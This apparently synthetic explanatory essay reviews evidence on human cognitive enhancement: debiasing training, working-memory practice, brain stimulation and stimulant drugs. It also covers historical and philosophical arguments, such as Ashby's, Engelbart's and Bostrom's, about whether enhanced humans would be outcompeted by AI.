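# Human cognitive enhancement and whether enhanced humans would be outcompeted by AI

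## What enhancement is and what being outcompeted would mean

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to think, learn, remember or decide above what it would otherwise be. A drug that restores a patient's lost attention is therefore a treatment, but it counts as enhancement when a healthy student takes it. The definition covers coffee and schooling, and would also cover brain implants that nobody has yet built.

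Most people who want to improve their minds have ordinary reasons, such as passing an examination or staying alert on a night shift. But as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that used to need human thought, some hope that humans can stay competitive by enhancing their own minds. Others reply that any mind still recognisably human would lose the competition, and that a mind able to win it would no longer hold human values. Both camps use "enhancement" and "outcompeted" loosely, so this section defines the terms first.

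### The four routes

The proposals differ in what they change. The mildest change only a person's habits of reasoning and leave the brain as it was. People learn to notice and correct their cognitive biases, which are systematic ways in which judgement departs from a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or one's own goals.

Biological enhancement alters the brain itself through drugs, electrical or magnetic stimulation, or genes, for instance when prospective parents choose among embryos. Links to machines leave the brain mostly unchanged and give it an external tool, as an ordinary screen and keyboard already do. A brain–computer interface (BCI) would do this more directly, by sending signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer into the brain.

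The most radical proposal is to move the mind into software. A brain emulation, also called an upload or digitised mind, is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has done this to a human being, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how it is usually imagined. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would then use the scans to map the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a powerful enough computer would run the reconstructed network.

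### What IQ measures and what it leaves out

Claims about enhancement often use IQ points. People who do well on one kind of mental test, like vocabulary, also tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic, pattern puzzles and remembering strings of digits. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor underlies these correlations, which psychologists still call general intelligence, or *g*. An IQ test estimates *g* by combining a person's results on many tasks.

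Test-makers then scale the results so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one SD of the average. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, two SDs above average, and one in 740 scores above 145.

An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age. The scale has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not think twice as well as someone with an IQ of 70. A treatment that added 15 points would move an average person to about the 84th percentile of untreated people. Estimating how much more that person could then accomplish requires evidence about work and discovery rather than test scores.

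The scale also leaves out much that matters in a competition. It captures only partly, or not at all, a person's goals, persistence, originality, social skills, freedom from bias, and knowledge beyond what the test samples. Because it ranks humans against each other, it has no natural place for a machine. A computer system may solve test items well and still differ from every human in speed, memory, or the ability to run as a thousand copies.

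### Where the hope of keeping up came from

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the idea an early technical form in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He started from a chart of IQ scores that showed few people above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that human intellect, like human muscle, has limits, and that looking for a new Archimedes to solve society's problems would achieve little. The chart is weaker evidence than he thought, because the lack of scores above 200 partly reflects how test-makers construct the scale. On the modern scale, 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution puts only about one person in 76 billion that high.

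Ashby's analogy with muscle does not depend on the chart. The Romans may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, he wrote, but the great gain in strength came when Watt turned to powers outside the human body. A workman of the 1950s controlled a thousand horsepower and supplied about a tenth of one horsepower himself. The same ratio of ten thousand to one would give an ordinary mind "an I.Q. of a million". The figure can only be rhetorical, since IQ is a rank.

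Ashby's mechanism was based on the idea that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of candidates. He measured the amount of selection by the size of the set. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to call one of them, a choice worth one bit of information. His secretary must then find that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, so his choice leads to a much larger selection, worth 15.6 bits. Likewise, a designer could specify what a good answer looks like and build a machine to search for it among more candidates than the designer could. This answers the objection that a machine can do no more than its maker put into it. But the machine then does nearly all of the thinking, and a reader today would more naturally call the result AI than an enhanced human.

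In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He listed four means by which a culture extends people's innate abilities: artifacts, language, methods of work, and the training needed to use the other three. He planned to add a computer with a display screen to the artifacts and let the other means adapt. In one of his examples, an architect designs a building on such a screen while the machine works out whether glare from the windows will blind drivers on the road above.

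Engelbart first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" and later accepted it, on the understanding that nobody's native intelligence would rise. On his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. He thought it unlikely that people's effectiveness at the time was limited by their intelligence, and he expected gains comparable to those in travel since the days of the horse and sailing boat. In his one experiment, he and his colleagues made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick, and found that they wrote more slowly and less precisely and that their arms got tired. He inferred that a culture with only such pencils would have kept different records and had different thoughts, which is plausible but goes well beyond what the experiment showed.

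The programme succeeded as engineering. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) recounts how it influenced Alan Kay at Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple, and through them much of modern computing. The essay also describes how intelligence augmentation, which has people and machines work together, has long competed for money and talent with AI research, which has mostly aimed to have machines do the whole task.

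In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected intelligence greater than human to appear between 2005 and 2030 and to end the human era soon afterwards. It could come from AI, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification and thought it probably much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he became unsure. Amplifying individuals might create what one of his reviewers called a rather sinister elite. He also thought that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

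Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) that machines would equal humans within forty years. He wrote that human DNA would then be "out of a job", having lost an evolutionary race. His remedy, as Roger Penrose described it in The New York Review of Books, was to join the computers if we cannot beat them. Moravec did not expect everyone to join. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), most people stop competing and live on taxes from automated industry, and they may improve their bodies and intelligence "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants to become a robot must give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave the Earth.

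The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a more optimistic version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted that people would merge with their technology and that the decisive change would come in 2045. In the AI safety literature, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, listed merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses to the danger from AI as generally capable as humans. The best-known advocate of merging today is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. According to *Would you get a brain chip implant?*, a January 2026 opinion piece in Mint, he planned to increase production that year as part of an effort to let humans keep pace with superintelligent AI.

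### Two senses of "outcompeted"

It is not obvious what happens to those who fail to keep pace. Bostrom's 2004 paper has the clearest treatment. He imagines a future in which minds can copy and redesign themselves and are subject to selection, the process by which variants that copy themselves or gain resources faster come to make up most of a population. Some of these minds, which he calls eudaemonic agents, stay conscious and still enjoy things like humour, love, art and play. Others discard whatever does not help them multiply.

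The eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two senses. In absolute displacement, other agents gradually obtain their resources until the eudaemonic agents have none left and become extinct. Bostrom calls this the typical outcome when one type of organism outcompetes another. In relative displacement, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

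If two populations start at one million each, and one stays the same size while the other grows by 10% per cycle, then after *n* cycles the growing population is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times as large as the other. A cycle may be a generation, a year or a week.

| Cycles | Faster population as a multiple of the slower | Slower population's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 28% |
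| 25 | 10.8 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 117 | 0.84% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.007% |

After 50 cycles, the slower population has fallen from half of the total to 0.84%, but it need not have shrunk. If it had grown by 3% per cycle, it would have more than quadrupled, and its share would still be 0.84% if the ratio of its rival's size to its own had still grown by 10% per cycle.

If the world instead has room for only two million in total, and the ratio between the populations changes as before, the slower population falls to about 17,000 members after 50 cycles and to fewer than one after 153. The same difference in growth therefore produces relative displacement when total resources grow fast enough and absolute displacement when they are fixed.

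Bostrom regards even relative displacement as a disaster because the faster agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used for something more meaningful. He compares the faster agents to a ravaging fire. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents could keep what they have in the long run. Their rivals might rob them openly or influence governments to pass laws in the rivals' favour, and a group with under one per cent of the wealth would struggle to stop either.

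The argument from lost opportunity needs two premises, both open to question. The first is that the faster agents take resources the others would have used. Bostrom concedes that strict property rights might confine the loss to resources the eudaemonic agents did not already own. He also grants that property-owning robots without feelings could, in theory, be good for everyone else on balance if they increased total resources by enough. A smaller share of a much larger total can still be a larger amount. By his own reasoning, then, the quantity of resources left for worthwhile lives is what counts, and the share matters mainly because it affects whether that quantity is safe.

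The argument also assumes that the winners do little of value with what they gain. Moravec denied this, saying in an interview excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism* that the robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. He fears successors that feel nothing, or whose lives are unbroken drudgery.

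An enhancement that gives the slower-growing population a one-time gain, even a big one, only delays the decline in its share of resources. If an intervention doubles that population's resources once but leaves its growth rate unchanged, a faster population with a 10% advantage per cycle restores the old ratio in a little over seven cycles. The slower population can hold its share steady only if enhancement raises its growth rate.

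The dispute therefore depends on three questions. The first is how much each route can add, and whether the gain comes once or compounds. The second is whether enhancement causes value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that it would not have approved of beforehand. Vinge asked of a mind that keeps growing for long enough and then looks back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" The third is whether the gain comes soon enough. A child selected as an embryo for its genes needs about two decades to become a working adult, while a software company can replace its product within months.

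## Whether cognitive biases can be removed, and at what cost

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce systematic errors of judgement. Debiasing training needs no drug or implant and can take less than an hour. Psychologists were long pessimistic about it because people who had learned to avoid an error in class often made it again in a new setting. Experiments since 2015 have been more encouraging, although most measured the effect with tests that resembled the training.

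### Three biases and the standards they violate

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first number one encounters. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. This is a bias because an estimate should depend only on evidence about the quantity, and the wheel provided none. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples of participants and found large effects.

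Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Peter Wason's card task from the 1960s is a common test for it. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The logically correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and only about one in ten gets it right. Psychologists dispute how much of the failure comes from seeking confirmation, since people may just pick the cards that the rule mentions.

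The sunk-cost bias makes people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) gives the example of Sam, who has spent $200 on one programme and cannot get it back. Another programme would now return $100 more. A person who wants the best expected return should ignore the $200 and switch, but some people stay.

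### What training achieves

A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the experiments that revived interest in debiasing. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh either to watch a 30-minute video about three biases or to play a computer game about the same three for roughly an hour. In the first experiment's game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that invite bias. After each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their decisions were, and sets practice problems.

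The first experiment covered the belief that one is less biased than one's peers, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, and confirmation bias. The second covered the assumption that others think and feel as one does, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it looks, and anchoring. The laboratory part was completed by 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second, and about four fifths of them took a follow-up test online. The table shows how much the overall bias score fell, first as a percentage and then as Cohen's *d*, the change in standard deviations.

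| Training | Fall right after training | Fall at follow-up | *d* right after | *d* at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, experiment 1 (follow-up at 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Video, experiment 1 | 19% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Game, experiment 2 (follow-up at 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Video, experiment 2 | 26% | 19% | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These are large effects by the standards of psychology, but neither experiment had an untrained group. Everyone took similar tests three times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The values of *d* also measure changes within the same people, so they are not directly comparable with differences between a trained and an untrained group.

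In the first experiment, the game covered three forms of confirmation bias, but players also improved on three forms it had not covered, which suggests that they had learned more than particular answers. The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart, but it reduced those biases less, so being able to name a bias evidently does little to prevent it.

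None of this shows that trained people decide better when nobody is testing them for bias. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) looked for such an effect at HEC Paris, a business school. Students signed up for a session with the first of the two games and, in an ordinary class, solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told them the two were connected. In the case, each student had to decide whether a racing team should race on a cold day. A graph of past engine failures left the role of temperature unclear, but students who compared it with a graph of races without failures could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

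Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the two shares. The difference is 13 percentage points, so the training changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still chose the worse option. The effect did not decline significantly among students who had played the game more than six weeks before.

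The experiment was neither randomised nor preregistered. Students picked their own sessions, and better decision-makers may have picked earlier ones. The trained students also scored higher on a short test of the tendency to question one's first answer. To check whether this self-selection explained the result, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who had played within a day of the case, before or after it. The gap was larger in this group, with 50% of the trained and 86% of the untrained students choosing to race, but the group included only 50 people. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers stress that this is a single field experiment and needs to be replicated by others.

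*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with professionals. The researchers trained more than half of the people who assess national risks such as floods and terrorism for one European government, along with a group of master's students, in a 40-minute session that used the racing case as an exercise. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, but afterwards the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and the students to more than 45%. This experiment had no untrained group either. The researchers also note that people's blindness to their own biases does not correlate with intelligence, so raising a person's IQ would probably not cure it.

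Longer training seems to do more. Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 students in other philosophy classes at the same university. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, got students to commit to it, then spent the rest of the semester on harder cases in which they tended to forget it. Students rated how much reason a set of facts gave for a conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). For an argument based on sunk costs, the trained group's average fell from 5.4 to 1.4 while the other group's stayed at about 5.5, a difference of two standard deviations. The class also improved reasoning about cause and correlation, opportunity costs, and the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Sixteen months later, the differences were still at least 0.8 standard deviations.

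But only 28 trained students answered that last survey. Students chose their own classes, each test had one question per bias, and one of the researchers taught the trained group. The follow-up questions were new but had the same format as the original ones, which may have reminded the students of the rules. The result is good evidence that students can retain a rule for a long time, but weaker evidence that they use it in decisions such as buying a house.

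Randomised trials as a whole give a more modest estimate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 such trials with 10,941 students. The pooled improvement was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means an average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the review may be missing studies that found no effect.

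The findings on particular biases conflict. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post by members of the same team, reports that training barely reduced confirmation bias, although it did reduce it in the Paris and risk-analyst experiments. Judging probability by typicality also seemed hard to change in the pooled trials, yet Morewedge and colleagues found their largest effect there. Differences in method may partly explain these conflicts, since the post reports that games worked better than lectures and that students needed practice with immediate feedback.

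The evidence is weakest on how far training carries over into ordinary life. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet searched for studies that had either retested people after at least two weeks or measured their behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found twelve studies that had retested people, and only one of those, the Paris experiment, had also measured behaviour in a realistic setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions. Good training probably makes people somewhat less biased for months on problems like those they practised, and perhaps on others too.

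### Whether a bias is a defect

Even a training programme that worked perfectly would be an improvement only if the bias did harm. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many supposed errors come from simple rules that serve people well. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, base the argument on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

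Suppose a judge makes many estimates of the same kind. Bias is the average amount by which the estimates miss in one direction. Variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average, for instance because the judge reacts to accidental features of each case. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict, and since it is the same for every judge, we can ignore it when comparing them. A judge with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 2² + 1 = 5, which is lower than the 9 of an unbiased judge with a variance of 9.

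Removing the first judge's bias without any side effect would cut the error from 5 to 1. But if the judge removed the bias by considering more factors, each of them uncertain, the variance might rise. If it rose by more than 4, the error would be larger than before the correction.

Simple rules often have this advantage in practice. One of them, take-the-best, judges which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks the clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that separates the two. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared it on 20 data sets with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit the two methods, with 77% correct against 75%. On new data, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%, because regression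 had partly fitted chance patterns in the first sample.

Investment offers a similar case. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 mathematical methods for choosing a portfolio against the rule of splitting money equally among the available assets. None consistently beat the equal split. The paper estimates that, with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to do better.

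These results do not show that ignoring information is best. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) compares a range of models, from ordinary regression to simple rules. The best predictions usually came from models in between, which kept all the information but gave less weight to the unreliable parts. The calculations these models require may be too laborious for people but not for computers, so the case for simple rules rests partly on the limits of human calculation.

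Accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance also helps less when judges pool their estimates. If three unbiased judges each have a variance of 9 and their errors are independent, their average has an expected squared error of 3. If the three instead share a bias of 2 and each have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 4 + 1/3, or about 4.3, because averaging reduces scatter but not a shared bias. Large samples also reduce variance, so a bias that helps a person with little evidence can hurt an institution with a lot of it.

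A second defence of bias is that thinking takes effort. In *Resource-Rational Analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose judging a way of thinking by the value of the decisions it leads to, weighed against the time and computation it uses. The best strategy by this measure may allow some error in order to save time and computation.

Anchoring can result from a sensible trade-off between error and effort. Suppose a person starts from an anchor that is 16 units too high and adjusts in steps, each of which halves the remaining error and takes effort that the person values at 1.5 units of error. The sum of error and effort is 16 with no steps, 9.5 after one, 7 after two, 6.5 after three and 7 again after four. The person does best to stop after three steps and accept an answer that is still 2 units too high. If the effort of each step were worth only 0.1 units, the best stopping point would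 be after seven steps, with a remaining error of 0.125. On this account, a mind that can think with less effort should be less biased, and machines may be able to do that.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, tested the idea by varying the cost of time and of mistakes. As predicted, people adjusted further from an anchor when mistakes cost more, and less when time cost more. But much higher stakes do not seem to make bias disappear. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, offered some of their 1,236 students in Nairobi very large payments for correct answers to problems that included an anchoring task. Those students took 40% longer but did only slightly better or no better. If they had been saving effort and could have solved the problems by thinking harder, their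 answers should have improved much more. Many probably lacked the right method, which training can supply.

### Why evolution left the biases in place

Evolution gives a more general reason to doubt any easy improvement to the mind. If a small change to the brain would make people much more capable, we would expect it to have evolved long ago. In the 1990s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed what he called Algernon's law, that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse and then a man brilliant before both decline.

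Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg turned the suspicion into a method in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why humans have not already evolved that way. Without a good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of explanation, and each applies to some biases.

A trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits may be worth having now. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but matters little where food is plentiful. Some biases may also reflect past conditions. If running from a harmless rustle in the grass does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a predator does 100, it is better to run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1%. Someone who follows this rule near the threshold will run needlessly about 99 times in 100. Haselton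 and Buss (2000) argue in *Error Management Theory* that selection produced many biases this way, by favouring the less harmful mistake over the more accurate belief. In places without predators, the same caution may only cause missed opportunities.

Selection favours traits that spread genes, but people want other things. Contraception, for example, reduces reproduction, and many people are glad to have it. Confirmation bias may be another case. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and assessing what they say. On this account, the bias helps a speaker find arguments for one side, and listeners can supply the objections. Someone trying to find the truth alone has no listeners to do this, and so has reason to want less of the bias.

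Some improvements can be out of evolution's reach because selection works by small steps, each of which must at least do no harm. Randolph Nesse and George Williams have suggested that the human appendix persists because a slightly narrower one would become inflamed more easily, even though having none would be better. Surgeons can skip the intermediate stages by removing it. Correcting biases required knowledge that people lacked. Francis Galton worked out only in the nineteenth century why extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. No mutation could have put his explanation into a brain, but the students in the critical thinking class learned it in a semester.

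Debiasing by training therefore passes the test fairly easily, because it leaves the brain's basic design alone and adds a rule, like those of arithmetic, that people can choose not to use. A drug that suppressed a whole tendency, such as caution or quick judgement, would pass less easily. Algernon's law is also weaker than its name suggests, because it concerns reproductive success in past environments and rules out only changes that selection could have made and would have favoured. Some genetic proposals are meant to avoid it in other ways.

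### What a debiased person might lose

People often worry that biases are part of what makes them human, and that removing biases would also remove things people value. The usual example is partiality to friends, since a perfectly unbiased person, on this view, would care no more about a friend than about a stranger.

The worry conflates what a person cares about with what a person believes. Caring more about some people than others breaks no rule of logic or probability. Someone who would rather help a friend than two strangers may be pursuing their own goals without error. This preference is a bias only by the standard of impartial morality, which some philosophers accept and others reject. None of the training experiments described above taught people to care equally about everyone.

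Sunk costs are similar. The critical thinking class used the example of a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already invested. Someone who ignores sunk costs would reject that reason but could still stay out of love or because of a promise. A debiased person could be as loyal as before, unless that loyalty depended on thinking that leaving would waste past effort.

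Partiality in belief is harder to preserve. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), the philosopher Simon Keller argues that good friends sometimes believe better of each other than the evidence warrants, and Sarah Stroud makes a related case in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006). They think a good friend who hears a damaging story about you looks harder for an innocent explanation, which is close to the definition of confirmation bias.

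Some evidence suggests that such generosity does people good. *The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships* (Murray, Holmes and Griffin, 1996) followed dating couples for a year and found that relationships were more likely to last when the partners idealised each other. The study was not an experiment, so promising relationships may have produced the flattering beliefs rather than the reverse. Still, a person who corrected every rosy judgement might lose something. A friend can give the benefit of the doubt without believing anything false, by asking before condemning, but some people would consider that a poorer kind of friendship.

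The measured side effects are smaller. In Paris, trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. Students in the critical thinking class became slightly more doubtful of sound arguments as well as bad ones. At sixteen months, they rated one good argument 5.6 out of 7, while untrained students rated it 6.3. Bishop and colleagues could not tell whether this was excessive doubt or proper humility. Either way, this kind of training gives little reason to fear value drift, which is a more serious question for deeper changes to the mind.

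### Biases in language models

AI systems show cognitive biases too, so bias is not a disadvantage only for humans. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers, and both can pass on human errors. *The Bias Is in the Details* (Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias, using 2.8 million answers to variations on 220 decision problems. Depending on the test, between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers fitted the bias. Larger models were less biased in some cases, though far from all.

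Language models, however, show human biases only some of the time. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter in business. The models answered as people typically do in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a definite mathematical solution, but more biased when the answer depended on preferences, such as how much risk to take.

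Some biases are stronger in language models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave moral dilemmas to several models and samples of Americans. The models showed more omission bias, a preference for letting harm happen over causing it by acting. Most also leaned towards answering "no". As a result, their advice could flip depending on whether the question asked about doing something or refraining from it, unlike the human participants' advice. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns models into chatbots by comparing models before and after it.

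Developers have since replaced the models used in these tests, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Two structural differences between AI and humans are likely to last longer. First, copies of one model share its biases, so having a thousand copies vote on a question will cancel out random errors but not these biases. A diverse group of people may have an advantage there. Second, a developer who finds a bias can retrain the model once and replace every copy, whereas people have to learn one at a time and partly forget what they learn.

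### What debiasing adds to a competition with AI

In a contest for wealth or influence, better judgement, unlike a single gift of money, improves each new decision, so it can raise the rate at which a person's resources grow. But debiasing cannot keep raising that rate, because each bias can be fully removed only once. In the example of the judge with an expected error of 5, perfect debiasing reduces the error to 1. The remaining error comes from limited knowledge and inconsistency, which a competitor that keeps improving can continue to reduce.

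Real training falls well short of that ceiling. The best field result is a gain of 13 percentage points on one decision, and the average gain across randomised trials is about a quarter of a standard deviation on a test. Training also doesn't make anyone read faster, remember more or work in several places at once. If AI systems come to outperform people mainly through speed, knowledge and greater numbers, debiasing will close almost none of the gap.

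Debiasing training could matter more for how people handle competition with AI than for whether they win it. A company deciding whether to release an AI system after ambiguous warnings faces much the same problem as the students with the two graphs: the rewards of going ahead are obvious, and the evidence against it is easy to overlook. An hour or two of training for such decision-makers costs little, and a small improvement could matter a great deal when mistakes are serious. This assumes that the effect seen in Paris holds in other settings, which nobody has yet shown.

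## Raising intelligence by drugs, stimulation and genetics

Training against bias doesn't change how fast people learn or how well they can solve hard problems. People have tried to improve both with practice, electrical brain stimulation, pills and longer schooling, and a few parents now try to do so for their children by choosing among embryos. The gains so far range from zero to several IQ points. The much larger gains quoted for some other genetic methods are only calculated, because nobody has carried out those methods.

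### Practice and electric current

Working memory is the capacity to keep a few items in mind while using them, as in mental arithmetic. People with more of it tend to score higher on reasoning tests, so psychologists hoped that exercising it would raise intelligence in general. In dual n-back, the best-known exercise, a player watches a square jump around a grid while listening to a stream of letters, and presses a key whenever the position or the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. As the player improves, *n* goes up. Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2008) that young adults who did this for up to 19 days got better at pattern puzzles, and that longer training brought larger gains.

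Their comparison group did no training, so the trained group may simply have tried harder on the second test. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) gave their comparison group an equally demanding visual search task for the same 20 sessions. The n-back players became much better at n-back but no better on tests of intelligence. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) then pooled 87 publications and found no convincing gain in reasoning, verbal ability or arithmetic over comparison groups that had also done some kind of training. Even after two years of practising working-memory tasks, the 112 school pupils in Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm (2022) improved on the tasks with no accompanying rise in intelligence.

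The evidence for brain stimulation is more mixed. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current that makes the brain tissue beneath more excitable. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled single-session experiments in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure, although other researchers disputed how they pooled the results. Stimulation can also improve one function while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) in which current over one brain area helped people learn new number material but made them slower to use it automatically. Current over a different area had the opposite effects.

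Later experiments with other kinds of current look more promising. Grover, Wen and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 either sham treatment or 20 minutes of alternating current on four consecutive days. The current improved memory for either the beginning or the end of a word list, depending on the site and frequency, and the improvement lasted at least a month. Zacharopoulos, Cohen Kadosh and colleagues (2025) applied randomly varying current to the frontal lobes during five days of mathematics practice. The current mainly helped people whose frontal and parietal regions were weakly connected to begin with. Both results concern particular skills and suggest that stimulation brings weaker performers closer to the rest, but they give little reason to expect that it would improve the best performers.

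### Stimulants

Students and office workers take three prescription drugs hoping to think better. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, two signalling chemicals, from the gaps between neurons. Dextroamphetamine does this too and also increases the release of dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness, works in ways that pharmacologists understand less well.

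The clearest benefit of stimulants in healthy people is to memory. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help mainly when people are tested some time after learning, which suggests that the drugs strengthen memory storage. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, an earlier analysis of pooled methylphenidate trials found some effect on memory but none on attention or planning. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled a larger set of trials and found an effect on sustained attention. Across all cognitive tests, the average improvement was 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, with no significant effect for dextroamphetamine. An effect of 0.21 would equal about three points on an IQ scale, but the tests were not IQ tests and the effect wears off with the drug.

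Laboratory tests of memory and attention are short and simple, unlike most paid work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task. Participants saw items with different weights and values and had to choose the most valuable combination that fit within a knapsack's weight limit. No quick method always works, and many practical problems, such as planning a delivery round, have the same structure. Forty people aged 18 to 35 each came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they received one of the three drugs or a placebo, without knowing which.

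Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not change that share significantly. But the drugs slightly lowered the average value of what people packed. They also made people work harder. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones after a placebo. They gained less value each time they moved an item into or out of the knapsack. The first full knapsack they tried had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests a less systematic search. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, and those who were below average tended to rise above it.

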